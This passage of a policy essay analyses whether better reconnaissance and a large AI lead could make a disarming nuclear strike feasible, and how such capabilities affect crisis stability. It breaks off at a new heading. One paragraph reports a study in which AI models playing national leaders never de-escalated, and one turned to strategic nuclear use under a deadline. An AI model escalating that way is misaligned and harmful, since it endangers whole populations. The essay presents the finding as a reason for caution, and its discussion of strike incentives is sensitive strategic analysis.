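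Even a small chance of a shared fault can greatly increase the number of silos expected to survive an attack. If an attacker fires two warheads at each of 200 silos, and each warhead independently has a 90 per cent chance of destroying its target, about two silos survive on average. If there is also a 5 per cent chance that a common fault makes every warhead fail, the average rises to about 12. More importantly, the attacker faces a one-in-20 chance that all 200 silos survive. Adding warheads of the same type cannot remove that risk. Mixing land-based and submarine missiles reduces it, unless the fault lies in something both use, such as the target list.

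The defender may also launch under attack, leaving the attacker to hit empty silos. CSIS assumed in its silo figures that China does not do this, and noted that China had only three early-warning satellites. But in December 2025 the Pentagon judged that China's radars and infrared satellites allow it to order a counterstrike before the first warhead explodes, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*. China would still need armed missiles in the silos and leaders able to decide within minutes. An attacker can shorten the warning by firing from submarines; von Hippel puts the flight time from the North Atlantic to Moscow at about ten minutes.

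Submarines at sea require a separate calculation, which usually involves an assumption. Even if China's stay in protected waters near home, as CSIS expects, they could still fire at targets in Asia. So could its intermediate-range missiles. *Chinese nuclear weapons 2025* (2025) estimates that China had about 100 warheads for its DF-26 missiles, which have a range of 4,000 kilometres and could reach Japan and Guam. CSIS's calculation covers intercontinental missiles, so the United States would need more weapons to protect its bases and allies.

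An attacker may also have to disarm its opponent's allies. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, pimpale observes that a state that attacked one member of NATO might need to neutralise several arsenals at once. Russia, for example, would have to consider British and French submarines when planning an attack on the United States.

Finally, a count of surviving missiles doesn't include the people the attack would kill. Destroying silos usually requires explosions near the ground, which throw up radioactive soil. An attack on China's three new silo fields could expose millions of people to lethal fallout, and winter winds could carry a lethal dose about 700 kilometres from the Ordos field to Beijing. Lieber and Press (2016) argue that accurate weapons make it possible to destroy nuclear forces with almost no fallout. A smaller warhead can explode higher up and still destroy the target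 if it is accurate enough. But destroying the most silos may require different weapons from those that would kill the fewest civilians, and an attacker afraid of retaliation has a strong reason to prioritize destroying silos.

### Large and small arsenals

Russia and the United States could each destroy most of the other's silos. The United States could aim two warheads at each of Russia's 126 silos using only 252. However, Rethink Priorities' *Would US and Russian nuclear forces survive a first strike?* estimates that 990 to 1,500 American warheads would survive a Russian attack, and 450 to 1,240 Russian warheads would survive an American one. Even the lowest figure, 450, is twice Britain's stockpile.

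Russia's range is lower and wider partly because it depends more on how many launchers and submarines have left their bases. In 2006 Lieber and Press wrote that Russia could no longer count on its deterrent surviving. Von Hippel thinks they later became more cautious perhaps because Russia had begun keeping more submarines at sea and more mobile missiles in the field. A government can change those numbers much faster than it can build new missiles.

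North Korea has few places to hide and faces two opponents with modern reconnaissance. *Conventional Counterforce Dilemmas* (Bowers and Hiim, 2021) examines South Korea's effort to threaten the North's nuclear forces with conventional weapons. But not knowing how many warheads the North has may be as serious a problem for an attacker as not knowing where they are. If American planners expected 60 warheads and destroyed 60, but North Korea had 80, it would have 20 left. Lieber himself told Inside Science that North Korea would find countermeasures to whatever technology the United States developed.

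Pakistan has about seven times North Korea's area, which gives it more room to disperse its launchers, and it has a larger arsenal. South Asian Voices' *The New Era of Counterforce in South Asia* applies Lieber and Press's argument to India and Pakistan. If Pakistan had dispersed its 126 land-based launchers one by one, India would need 252 warheads to aim two at each, but it has only 190. In peacetime, though, a few explosions at garrisons could destroy many launchers at once. The United States has enough warheads for either attack, so Pakistan would depend much more on concealment against it.

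### How much retaliation is enough?

Specialists disagree about whether retaliation must be certain to deter an attack. NIDS's *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* describes optimists who believe even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly, because a small chance of nuclear retaliation is frightening enough. Denis Healey, a former British defence secretary, thought that a 5 per cent chance of American retaliation would deter the Soviet Union, but that it took a 95 per cent chance to reassure America's European allies. McGeorge Bundy, who advised President Kennedy, thought an attacker would need to destroy very nearly every weapon to be safe.

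Wu criticises Lieber and Press's earlier work for assuming that the United States has perfect intelligence, but he also doubts that the slightest uncertainty is enough to deter an attack. From China's history, he concludes that China's opponents began to respect its deterrent once it had missiles that could reach them and that were mobile and easy to hide. They could not check whether the missiles worked, so they probably assumed the worst. China's leaders knew more about their weapons' weaknesses and set themselves a higher standard. Wu considers this difference stabilising, since each side overestimates what the other could do.

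The historical record partly supports the optimists. Ludvik notes that stronger states have considered disarming small nuclear powers, but no crisis between them ended in such an attack. However, there have been few such crises, and he attributes the restraint partly to conventional deterrence, alliances, norms and geography. China's construction of hundreds of silos also suggests that its leaders no longer trust the low standard that Wu found in the earlier record.

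Missile defence complicates the question. CSIS says that 30 Chinese warheads would devastate American cities, but that advocates of better defences want to intercept attacks of about that size. If a defence had a 90 per cent chance of stopping each warhead, three of the 30 would still get through on average, and the chance of stopping all 30 would be about 4 per cent. Each warhead that got through would have a yield of 425 kilotons, about 28 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

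How many surviving enemy warheads leaders would risk depends on what they expect to happen if they do not attack. A 90 per cent chance of destroying every enemy weapon still leaves a 10 per cent chance of losing cities, which hardly any peacetime goal could justify. But a leader convinced that the enemy was about to launch everything might accept much worse odds.

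## Could a large lead in AI make a disarming strike possible?

A state far ahead in AI might be able to build the satellites and interceptors for a disarming strike much more cheaply than anyone can today. It would still have to find submarines that give off almost no signal, build on a huge scale while its rival watched, and trust a system it had never tested. A lead of several months would almost certainly be too short, but a lead of several years might be long enough. A rival that expected such a lead could take dangerous steps before anyone knew whether the strike would work.

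### The argument

The software in earlier sections searches for missiles in data that sensors have already collected. This argument concerns AI that does the work of researchers and engineers. Govind Pimpale, a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, an American think tank, has made the fullest case for it. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) is the short version of his much longer article on counterforce. The argument has four premises:

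1. AI does most of the design, software and management work in military research, so projects finish sooner.
2. Satellites, guidance systems and interceptors become about ten times cheaper.
3. The leading state fields them before its rival can adapt.
4. Its leaders trust the result enough to attack, or to threaten an attack.

Pimpale sets his scenario between 2032 and 2038 and thinks only the United States or China could attempt a disarming strike. He estimates that a state with a sufficient lead in AI would need two to five years to gain the ability to disarm its rival.

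| What the attacker must do | What it would build or use | Pimpale's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Find submarines | Radar and laser satellites, underwater drones | 2–4 years |
| Find dispersed mobile launchers | Radar satellites | Possible without an AI lead; first American launches planned for 2028 |
| Destroy silos with little fallout | Warheads that land within 10–15 metres | A yield of 0.3 kilotons would be enough |
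| Stop surviving missiles from the ground | Cheaper interceptors | About $3 million each, down from $70 million |
| Stop surviving missiles from space | 100,000 orbiting interceptors | About $20 billion; 3–5 years for missile defence as a whole |
| Delay the order to retaliate | Fast submarine-launched missiles, cyberattacks | Mostly possible already |

### Faster research

AI can speed up thinking more easily than it can speed up construction and testing. The slower work then limits the whole project, a rule that computer scientists call Amdahl's law:

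Speed-up = 1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*) / *s*)

Here *w* is the share of a project's time that goes into physical work, and *s* is how many times faster AI makes the rest. If physical work takes 20 per cent of the time and AI does everything else 100 times faster, the project finishes about five times faster, or only about twice as fast if physical work takes half the time. A tenfold speed-up is impossible unless physical work takes less than a tenth of the time. Pimpale accepts this limit and expects a new class of submarine to take five to seven years even if AI does almost all the design.

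*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, illustrates what a tenfold speed-up would mean. If undersea sensing began to advance ten times faster in 2030, navies would have a century's worth of progress by 2040, before the last of the twelve new American Columbia-class submarines had gone on its first deployment. The example is not a forecast, and the paper says that nobody can yet project how much AI will accelerate science.

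AI can make original discoveries, and Pimpale points to several in mathematics and physics. But a computer can check a proof in minutes, while a navy has to take a new sensor to sea and test it in different waters and seasons. Even a century of progress also would not change how quickly a submarine's magnetic field weakens with distance.

### Cheaper hardware

Pimpale cites the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, as evidence for the tenfold fall in cost. Research and development makes up 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, administration and sales make up 21 to 22 per cent, and making and launching rockets accounts for the remaining 31 to 51 per cent.

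These figures support a smaller saving than he expects. If AI made research and administration free, costs would fall only by a factor of two or three. To reach a tenth of today's cost, the companies would also have to make and launch their rockets for 68 to 80 per cent less. Some of that saving is plausible, because manufacturing also employs engineers and AI could make components cheaper. A star tracker, which measures a satellite's orientation, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost a few thousand. But a company that launches few rockets spends an unusually large share of its money on research, so free research would save a smaller share of the costs of a factory making 100,000 interceptors. Pimpale considers mass production the largest technical uncertainty, since much of what factory workers know has never been written down for an AI to learn.

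### Finding the hidden weapons

Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, think AI will probably not end nuclear deterrence. They explained why in a podcast interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

Winter-Levy stresses that an attacker would have to find all of a rival's submarines at once, because a single one can carry up to 200 warheads. Some of the attacker's drones and sensors would have to operate in waters where the rival could sabotage them. The rival could also create false targets by playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers.

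Pimpale agrees that no state can find all of a rival's submarines today and that better sonar alone would not be enough. His argument relies on combining sonar with magnetic sensors, radar satellites that look for wakes, and lasers that can reach about 200 metres down. But a submarine can weaken its noise, its wake and the laser's echo all at once by moving slowly at depth. The lasers also need clear weather, so an attacker would have to wait until skies were clear over every patrol area at the same time.

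Pimpale's most speculative suggestion is to detect neutrinos, particles that a submarine's reactor emits in large numbers and that pass through almost anything. Physicists recently detected reactor neutrinos using a target weighing only 3 kilograms. But the number reaching a detector falls with the square of distance, so a detector 10 kilometres from a reactor receives 250,000 times fewer than one 20 metres away. He hopes quantum effects could make detectors vastly more sensitive, but says it is unknown whether such a device is physically possible.

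The disagreement is narrower on mobile launchers. Winter-Levy grants that AI is well suited to searching for them. Lalwani's main reason for doubt is that hiding them is cheap. Without advanced AI, the rival can cover roads with netting, build decoys or, in a war, attack satellites to open gaps in their coverage.

Pimpale accepts that Russia or China could build tunnels of radar-blocking wire mesh within months, then considers how each side might respond. The leader's satellites could use lasers tuned to exhaust gases to detect running engines through the mesh. The rival could then seal and ventilate the tunnels, or power its launchers from an electric rail. It would then have replaced a cheap force that could use any road with an expensive network of fixed shelters. Pimpale concludes that many launchers would plausibly survive an attack on the finished tunnels, so the leader would have imposed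 a heavy cost on its rival without disarming it.

### Intercepting what is left

Missile defence matters most to Pimpale's case because with it the attacker could miss some targets and still succeed. The United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with about a 55 per cent chance of success. Orbiting interceptors would hit missiles while their engines were still burning, before they could release warheads and decoys.

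His $20 billion estimate is based on interceptors that weigh a tonne each and cost $100,000 to make and $100,000 to launch. At today's launch price of about $1,600 per kilogram and the manufacturing cost the US government projected for a similar system in 1988, the total would be roughly $250–310 billion. That excludes replacing interceptors as they wear out, but a country that spends over $800 billion a year on defence could still afford it.

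The number of interceptors is a bigger problem than the price of each. Most of them would be over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment, so Pimpale calculates that stopping one missile would take 10,000 interceptors in orbit, and stopping ten fired from the same place would take 100,000. American, Russian and Chinese missile submarines each carry more than ten missiles.

This undermines Pimpale's claim about the cost-exchange ratio, which is the amount one side must spend to cancel an extra weapon bought by the other. He compares a $100,000 interceptor with a $1 million missile and concludes that AI could give the advantage to missile defence. But if each extra missile on a submarine requires 10,000 more interceptors in orbit, cancelling it would cost $2 billion at his prices. The figure may be lower, because a submarine needs about a minute between launches and the satellites move roughly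 450 kilometres in that time. Even if 1,000 interceptors were enough, they would cost 200 times as much as the missile.

Ground-based interceptors would form a second layer, and Pimpale thinks they could handle 20 missiles with 16 warheads each. That depends on telling warheads from decoys. Winter-Levy points out that decoys often cost much less than interceptors, and that a rival could alter its missile tests to mislead any AI trained on them. Even a perfect missile defense would not stop a nuclear torpedo or a smuggled bomb.

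### Delaying the order to retaliate

An attacker might also try to block the rival's orders. Lalwani says the American command system has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars, aircraft and bunkers. Some states have command bunkers about 700 metres underground, which would probably survive a direct hit. Winter-Levy notes that finding these bunkers was never the difficulty.

He considers cyberattacks the most plausible way for AI to weaken command systems, and the hardest to assess. The attacker would have to stay undetected inside some of the world's best-protected networks, and it could not test its software on them without appearing to start a war. A successful attack might only delay retaliation. British submarines, for example, carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate if the country has been destroyed.

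Pimpale considers launch under attack the easiest obstacle to overcome, and the one where AI matters least, because missiles from nearby submarines would already leave leaders almost no time to decide. But he expects that cutting communications with silos would be difficult if the rival has buried enough cables. The rival could also prepare to launch sooner, though this would make false alarms more dangerous.

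### Fielding it before the rival adapts

In Pimpale's analysis, a disarming strike is easiest when it comes without warning, while mobile launchers are in their garrisons and many submarines are in port. But no state could hide 100,000 interceptors, about ten times the number of Starlink satellites in orbit. A rival that saw them being deployed over several years could send its mobile launchers on patrol and keep more submarines at sea. The leading state therefore has to choose between surprise and a strong missile defence, although Pimpale's plan works much better with both. He replies that a state with better AI would overcome each countermeasure faster than its rival could devise another.

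The length of the lead also matters. Pimpale puts the current American lead over China at about seven months, far shorter than the two to five years he allows for building the weapons. With a lead that short, China would have equally good AI for most of the construction period. He thinks the lead could grow as AI speeds up its own development and governments guard AI secrets more closely.

Winter-Levy considers it critical whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than threatened states adapt. He and Lalwani would worry much more about a "fast takeoff", in which AI went from below human ability to far above it within weeks or months. Slower progress could also open a dangerous gap if bureaucracy or politics delayed a threatened state's response.

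Winter-Levy adds that an improvement in intelligence analysis could be invisible to rivals. They can see new satellites, but not a new program that finds more in pictures the leader already has. There is a serious possibility that such a program could expose mobile launchers, which appear in many of those pictures. It is much less likely to expose submarines, because existing data contain so little trace of them.

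### Would leaders act on it?

Lalwani asks what a president would do if officials announced that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty. The president would have to believe that the system had identified every decoy, then order an attack that nobody could fully rehearse. Pimpale calls coordination by far the biggest uncertainty in suppressing a rival's launch, because several services would have to prepare for months without a leak.

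He also thinks that smaller warheads would weaken the moral objection. A 1986 study estimated that fallout from an attack on American silos with 500-kiloton weapons would kill between 2.2 and 14.9 million people. He expects tens of thousands of deaths with 0.3-kiloton warheads. But no intercontinental missile is yet accurate enough to destroy silos with such small warheads, and smaller warheads would not reduce the attacker's fear of retaliation.

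The leader could instead reveal its advantage and demand concessions, but the details that would make the threat believable would also help the rival counter it. Winter-Levy also doubts that superior technology produces obedience. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic strength, yet they have struggled to coerce it on anything it cares about deeply.

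### Why belief in a lead could be dangerous

A state that expects to lose its deterrent may decide to act while it still can. In simplified form, attacking the leader's AI programme looks better than waiting if:

*C* < *p* × *L*

*C* is the expected harm to the state from attacking now, *L* is the loss it would suffer if its rival could disarm it, and *p* is its own estimate of the chance that its rival will be able to do so. Because *p* is a belief, the danger exists even if the disarming strike would fail.

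Pruet and colleagues similarly argue that if AI's benefits arrive slowly, the weaker state has time to respond and little reason to attack. If it expects its rival to gain a sudden and decisive advantage, preventive war becomes attractive. Research inside a data centre is hard to observe, so the weaker state may have to guess which situation it is in.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose to manage this danger through "mutually-assured AI malfunction", in which each state would expect rivals to sabotage any attempt to gain a decisive lead in AI. But sabotage could escalate. Many American data centres are in northern Virginia, and Pimpale warns that the United States could mistake a conventional missile attack on them for a nuclear strike on its leaders in nearby Washington.

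The weaker state could also change how it controls its own weapons. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) are unsure whether even artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most valuable work) could disable a nuclear arsenal, because the weapons use fairly simple technology and are not connected to networks. But Goldstein and Salib expect states that feared this to take extreme precautions. A government could let more officers order a launch, or build a "dead hand" that fired automatically unless someone regularly sent a coded signal to stop it. It could also threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile on its own territory and risk a nuclear winter, which no missile defence could prevent.

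These measures might let a state preserve deterrence without matching the leader's AI, but they would make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely. A state could also adopt some of them long before its rival had finished a satellite constellation. Lalwani therefore advises governments to be careful with talk of racing to build an AI wonder weapon, since such talk could intensify nuclear competition even if the weapon never worked.

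## How does better reconnaissance change behaviour in a crisis?

Better reconnaissance can give the side that has it a reason to strike first, and it makes the other side more afraid of an attack. The temptation to strike is strong only if leaders believe they could destroy almost every enemy weapon, because even a few surviving warheads could destroy several cities. The case for these dangers rests mostly on argument rather than observation. In the most relevant wargame, overconfident attackers were a greater danger than frightened defenders. Reconnaissance can also calm a crisis by showing that an opponent is not preparing to attack.

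### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) describes a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. Schelling first asked in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958) whether such fears could reinforce each other until two rational governments fought a war that neither wanted.

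He found that they usually could not, provided each side knows how likely the other is to attack by accident or irrationally. In his example, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0, and suffering a surprise attack −0.5. If each side has a 20 per cent chance of attacking irrationally, both still do better by waiting. If that chance exceeds 50 per cent for either side, both attack at once. The danger therefore jumps when one side crosses the threshold, rather than building up gradually through each side's fear of the other's fear.

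Better reconnaissance can lower this threshold by making a first strike more effective. In a simpler version of the model, *A* is the cost of suffering a first strike, *R* is the cost of the weakened retaliation that follows one's own first strike, and *p* is the believed chance that the opponent will attack. Striking first costs *R* for certain, while waiting costs *A* with probability *p*. Striking first therefore looks better when:

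*p* > *R* / *A*

If *A* is 100 and *R* is 80, leaders would have to be more than 80 per cent sure of an attack. If better reconnaissance reduces *R* to 20, that threshold falls to 20 per cent.

### When a few warheads are too many

*R* falls that much only if harm shrinks in proportion to the number of surviving warheads. But the first few warheads to hit cities would do far more harm than later ones. The table sets the harm from even a small retaliation at 75 and keeps *A* at 100.

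| What the attacker expects | *R* | Strike looks better if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Large retaliation | 80 | 80% |
| Small retaliation, with harm in proportion | 20 | 20% |
| Small retaliation that still costs 75 | 75 | 75% |
| 50% chance of no retaliation, otherwise 75 | 37.5 | 38% |
| 90% chance of no retaliation, otherwise 75 | 7.5 | 8% |

On these assumptions, finding most of an opponent's weapons hardly changes the incentive to attack unless leaders think they might destroy all of them. In 1962, President Kennedy decided not to bomb the missiles in Cuba when the Air Force expected to destroy 90 per cent of them. His decision fits this pattern, although he had other reasons for restraint.

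The model also leaves out the option of waiting and deciding later. A leader who can still strike tomorrow has little reason to strike today when the chance of war is 21 per cent. The pressure to strike is much greater if the opportunity is about to disappear, or if leaders are certain of war, which puts *p* at 100 per cent.

### Use or lose

Analysts often argue that a state with vulnerable weapons would feel pressure to use them before it lost them. This argument has less support in the model than one might expect when the state is weak. A country with 60 warheads could do little to reduce American retaliation by firing first, so its *R* is almost as high as its *A*, and firing first would guarantee an attack that might not otherwise happen.

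A vulnerable state might instead use a few nuclear weapons to frighten its opponent into stopping. *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018) suggests that Russia might do this in extreme circumstances if American conventional weapons were destroying its nuclear forces, or if it believed they soon would. Russia and China worry about conventional attack because a threat to answer it with nuclear weapons may not be credible. They also fear that American missile defences could intercept whatever missiles survived.

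*Strategic Stability and Its Limits* recounts how, during the Berlin crisis of 1961, Thomas Schelling advised Kennedy that if the United States had to use nuclear weapons, it should use them in a limited way, to signal resolve rather than to win a battle. Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, objected that using three weapons might bring six in reply and then twelve, until one side decided to exploit the advantages of a first strike. Good reconnaissance strengthens his objection, because a state that can find its opponent's remaining weapons can try to destroy them instead of continuing a limited exchange.

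An opponent's beliefs about a reconnaissance system matter as much as the technology itself. Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn held three RAND workshops in 2017, each with 15 to 19 specialists in AI, nuclear security or related policy. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), they conclude that a system for tracking launchers can be destabilising if rivals merely think it works, and that a system that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that already does. These conclusions are expert judgement, but they fit the model, in which every term is something leaders believe.

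### The window before launchers disperse

The earlier calculation for China showed that far more mobile launchers survive an attack once they have left their garrisons. An attacker that expects war therefore has a reason to strike before the launchers leave, and their owner has a reason to send them out early.

Dispersing nuclear launchers can look like preparation for an attack. Acton and his colleagues warn that the United States could misread a Chinese dispersal this way even if China intended to keep its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. The dispersal looks less alarming to an observer who thinks China would often disperse its launchers out of fear alone.

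Suppose American leaders see a 10 per cent chance that China is about to attack, and think there is a 90 per cent chance it would disperse its launchers before doing so. If they think China would also disperse them 60 per cent of the time when it was only afraid, seeing launchers leave raises their estimate of an attack to 14 per cent. If they think China would disperse them only 10 per cent of the time when afraid, the estimate rises to 50 per cent. The timing is also bad, because the estimate rises while most of the launchers are still within reach and *R* is at its lowest.

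Regular dispersal exercises would reduce this danger because the observer would learn that launchers often leave their bases for harmless reasons. But the exercises would also give the observer more practice at tracking the launchers.

Once the launchers have scattered, any chance to attack one would be brief. Geist and Lohn report a RAND model of how many weapons it takes to destroy a launcher that keeps moving after it is last seen. With a submarine-launched missile that takes ten minutes to arrive, the attacker needs three warheads of 475 kilotons or five of 100 kilotons. With nuclear cruise missiles fired from nearby, the attacker needs only one or two, and if the flight takes only a few minutes, conventional weapons might be enough.

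To exploit this, the attacker would have to station weapons close to the launchers, and each opportunity would last minutes. The attacker would feel pressure to act quickly, and the defender would have good reason to treat the deployment as an emergency. A panellist at a roundtable described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) argued that slow responses can help prevent escalation because they leave time for diplomacy.

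### Warning systems and delegated authority

A state that fears losing its missiles can plan to launch them under attack, but a false warning could then start a war. Schelling showed that each side's fear can increase the other's, even when both governments are rational. A warning system can miss a real attack or report a false one, and on a fixed budget, reducing one error increases the other. A government that grows more afraid will act on weaker evidence. That makes it more likely to launch by mistake, which gives its opponent a reason to act on weaker evidence too.

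A crisis also gives leaders more reason to believe an alarm. Suppose a system detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in a thousand. If leaders think the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, an alarm should raise their estimate to about 0.1 per cent. If they think the chance is one in a hundred during a crisis, the same alarm should raise it to 91 per cent. In 1983 a Soviet warning system malfunctioned and falsely reported an American attack. The duty officer judged the report to be false, which would have been harder if the two countries had already been fighting.

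AI might reduce both kinds of error. In a paper for the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable, Austin Long suggests using AI to combine radar and infrared data with intelligence about an opponent's readiness. He thinks the risk of an AI false alarm is probably modest compared with the risk from today's semi-automated system. But readiness data could make a false alarm more convincing in a crisis, when an opponent may have raised its alert level only because it is afraid.

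A government that fears losing its leaders can also let others launch without them. Long describes the Soviet Perimetr system as "an algorithmic form of pre-delegation" that, once activated and if certain conditions were met, would enable a launch without further action by the leadership. Geist and Lohn explain that the system would pass launch authority to field commanders, so a human would still make the final decision. The Soviet Union apparently rejected a fully automatic version.

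*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites survey experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because humans have less control. These surveys measure how people judge a threat, not what leaders do under attack. If the finding holds for leaders, a vulnerable state could use automation to strengthen deterrence, but it would have to accept a greater risk of accidental war.

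### Satellites with two jobs

Satellites that could track missile launchers also track ships and tanks, so an opponent would have good reason to attack the satellites in a conventional war. This is one form of entanglement, the sharing of satellites, bases or weapons between nuclear and conventional missions. Acton (2018) warns in *Escalation Through Entanglement* that conventional weapons can increasingly threaten such shared systems, even those in space or far from the fighting.

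In a conventional war, China might attack American early-warning satellites so that its conventional missiles could get past regional defences. American leaders could mistake this for the opening of a nuclear attack. Even if they did not, they might fear losing the ability to find China's mobile missiles if the war later became nuclear. Acton and his colleagues call this loss the closing of the "damage-limitation window". The more a state relies on satellites to find launchers, the more pressure it would feel to act before it lost those satellites.

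Russia or China could misread American actions in the same way. Russian early-warning radars also track objects in space, so the United States might attack them to protect its satellites. Russia might then conclude that a nuclear strike was coming. China might be unable to tell whether American forces were hunting its attack submarines or its missile submarines.

New weapons could make attacks on early-warning satellites more likely. Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, points out that these satellites are probably the best existing way to detect the launch of long-range hypersonic gliders. If the United States deploys conventional gliders, it will therefore have a new reason to attack Russian and possibly Chinese warning satellites. Losing those satellites would be more frightening for a state that planned to launch under attack, as China may increasingly do.

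AI could also concentrate risk in fewer places. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* argues that highly centralised command or information-processing nodes can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation. A single system that combined reports from every sensor would be such a node and a valuable target. Several separate systems would be slower but harder to disable.

These arguments are plausible, but no war between major nuclear powers has tested them. Acton and his colleagues rely on military doctrine and on evidence that many systems serve both nuclear and conventional purposes. In *Entanglement*, Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov say that politicians and military experts, including those in Russia, underestimate the danger because they assume any escalation would be deliberate. Keep-out zones around satellites might reduce the ambiguity.

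### Fear or overconfidence?

The best experimental evidence concerns cyberattacks rather than reconnaissance, but it bears on the same question. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, ran a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a dispute over territory with an equally strong rival. There were two scenarios, one more intense than the other. The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of four groups:

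| | Own nuclear command system vulnerable | Own system not vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| **Has a way into the rival's system** | Both sides exposed | Advantage |
| **Has no way in** | Disadvantage | Neither side exposed |

Fear of vulnerability gave teams no immediate incentive to use nuclear weapons first, but vulnerability did encourage them to delegate launch authority or rely on automation. The riskiest behaviour came from teams that had a way into the rival's system. Their overconfidence encouraged nuclear alerts and aggressive attacks on the rival's nuclear forces.

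These results support the doubts about use-or-lose panic and the concern about delegation. They are weaker evidence about a state like North Korea, because the two sides in the game were equals. The players also knew that nobody would die if they were wrong.

Machine judgements could produce the same overconfidence. In the earlier example of 100 launchers, an attacker with a 99 per cent chance of finding each launcher, and a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one it found, had only a 13 per cent chance of destroying them all. If any retaliation counts as a loss of 75, that attacker should wait unless it is at least 65 per cent sure that the opponent will attack. But if its software estimated the chance of complete success at 90 per cent, the threshold would appear to be only 8 per cent. We know such an error is possible because the Air Force classifier's estimate of its own accuracy was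 far too high.

Geist and Lohn expect that once AI plays military wargames better than people, commanders will trust its advice at least as much as they trust human advisers. They think this trust may be unjustified, because there has never been a nuclear exchange to learn from and an opponent would try to corrupt the system's data. Scharre and Depp (2026) report in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that the Pentagon is prioritising AI for intelligence analysis and planning, but not for nuclear operations. Misplaced confidence in AI is therefore more likely to reach a president through an intelligence briefing than through an automated launch system.

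Payne tested how AI models behave in a crisis by having GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises, with 329 turns in all. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, although models sometimes reduced the level of violence. GPT-5.2 won 75 per cent of its games against other models when there was a deadline, but none when there wasn't. One model that seemed passive in open-ended games became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline meant defeat.

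A brief chance to destroy mobile launchers would create this kind of deadline, so Payne's result is a reason to be cautious about AI advice in such moments. It is poor evidence of how human leaders would act, and newer models may behave differently. The European Leadership Network's *Play to Prevent* calls for more experiments on how AI influences real decision-makers.

### What past crises suggest

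On 24 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the United States raised its forces to DEFCON 2, one step below the highest alert. *Wormhole Escalation in the New Nuclear Age* (2020) notes that it had never done so before and had not done so since. The Soviet Union did not attack in response, so even an extreme alert need not provoke a first strike. But Soviet leaders faced a much larger American arsenal and had little hope of reducing American retaliation by striking first. The case is weaker evidence of how a state would act if it believed it could disarm its opponent.

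Wars that begin from fear of an opponent are fairly common. *Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* counts 79 major interstate wars since Napoleon and estimates that 29 per cent were pre-emptive or preventive (19 to 33 per cent, depending on the definitions). The estimate cannot show how often fear of a surprise attack started a war, because it combines pre-emptive wars, which respond to an attack that seems imminent, with preventive wars, which respond to a threat that may emerge years later. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* criticises Schelling and his contemporaries for basing the fear of surprise attack on a simplistic reading of history. This criticism is a reason to doubt how often Schelling's model applies, but it does not show that the model's logic is flawed.

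### When a clear view calms a crisis

Schelling also thought surveillance could prevent a panic. In *Arms Control* he proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union each invite the other to send a "Special Surveillance Force" to watch its military behaviour. The observers would report home immediately through channels their own government trusted, so the host state could show it was not preparing to attack.

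Good sensors can partly reassure a government that a rival is not preparing to attack, even without the rival's cooperation. Suppose the government sees a 20 per cent chance of attack. Its sensors would detect preparations for an attack 90 per cent of the time, and would give a false alarm 5 per cent of the time when no attack was coming. If they detect nothing, the estimate falls to less than 3 per cent. But missiles in silos and on submarines at sea can fire with little visible preparation. If the sensors would detect a coming attack only 30 per cent of the time, detecting nothing lowers the estimate only to 16 per cent.

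In 1961, American satellite photographs helped dispel the belief that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles. It is easier to correct an error about the size of a force than to show what a government intends to do with it in the next hour.

Geist and Lohn think better intelligence could make threats of surprise attack less plausible and even allow smaller arsenals. That would require rivals to have equally good intelligence, peaceful intentions and well-founded confidence in their systems. Their workshop participants expected the danger to be greatest just after a new capability appeared, before governments understood its faults.

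Equal intelligence on both sides may be the hardest condition to meet. If American satellites show that China's launchers are still in their garrisons, American leaders may feel safer, while Chinese leaders may learn only that the United States knows where to target them. Many governments can buy commercial satellite images, which narrows this gap, but the images do not show China where American submarines are at sea.

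Schelling's model suggests that the stronger side can gain by reassuring the weaker one. He compares rivals to distrustful business partners who each need a padlock on a shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him. Similarly, a state may benefit from improving its opponent's warning system or visibly limiting its own ability to attack by surprise. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling also favoured forces that could survive an attack, partly to protect against war by false alarm. A government that expects its weapons to survive can wait to see whether a warning is real.

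## How have nuclear-armed states responded?

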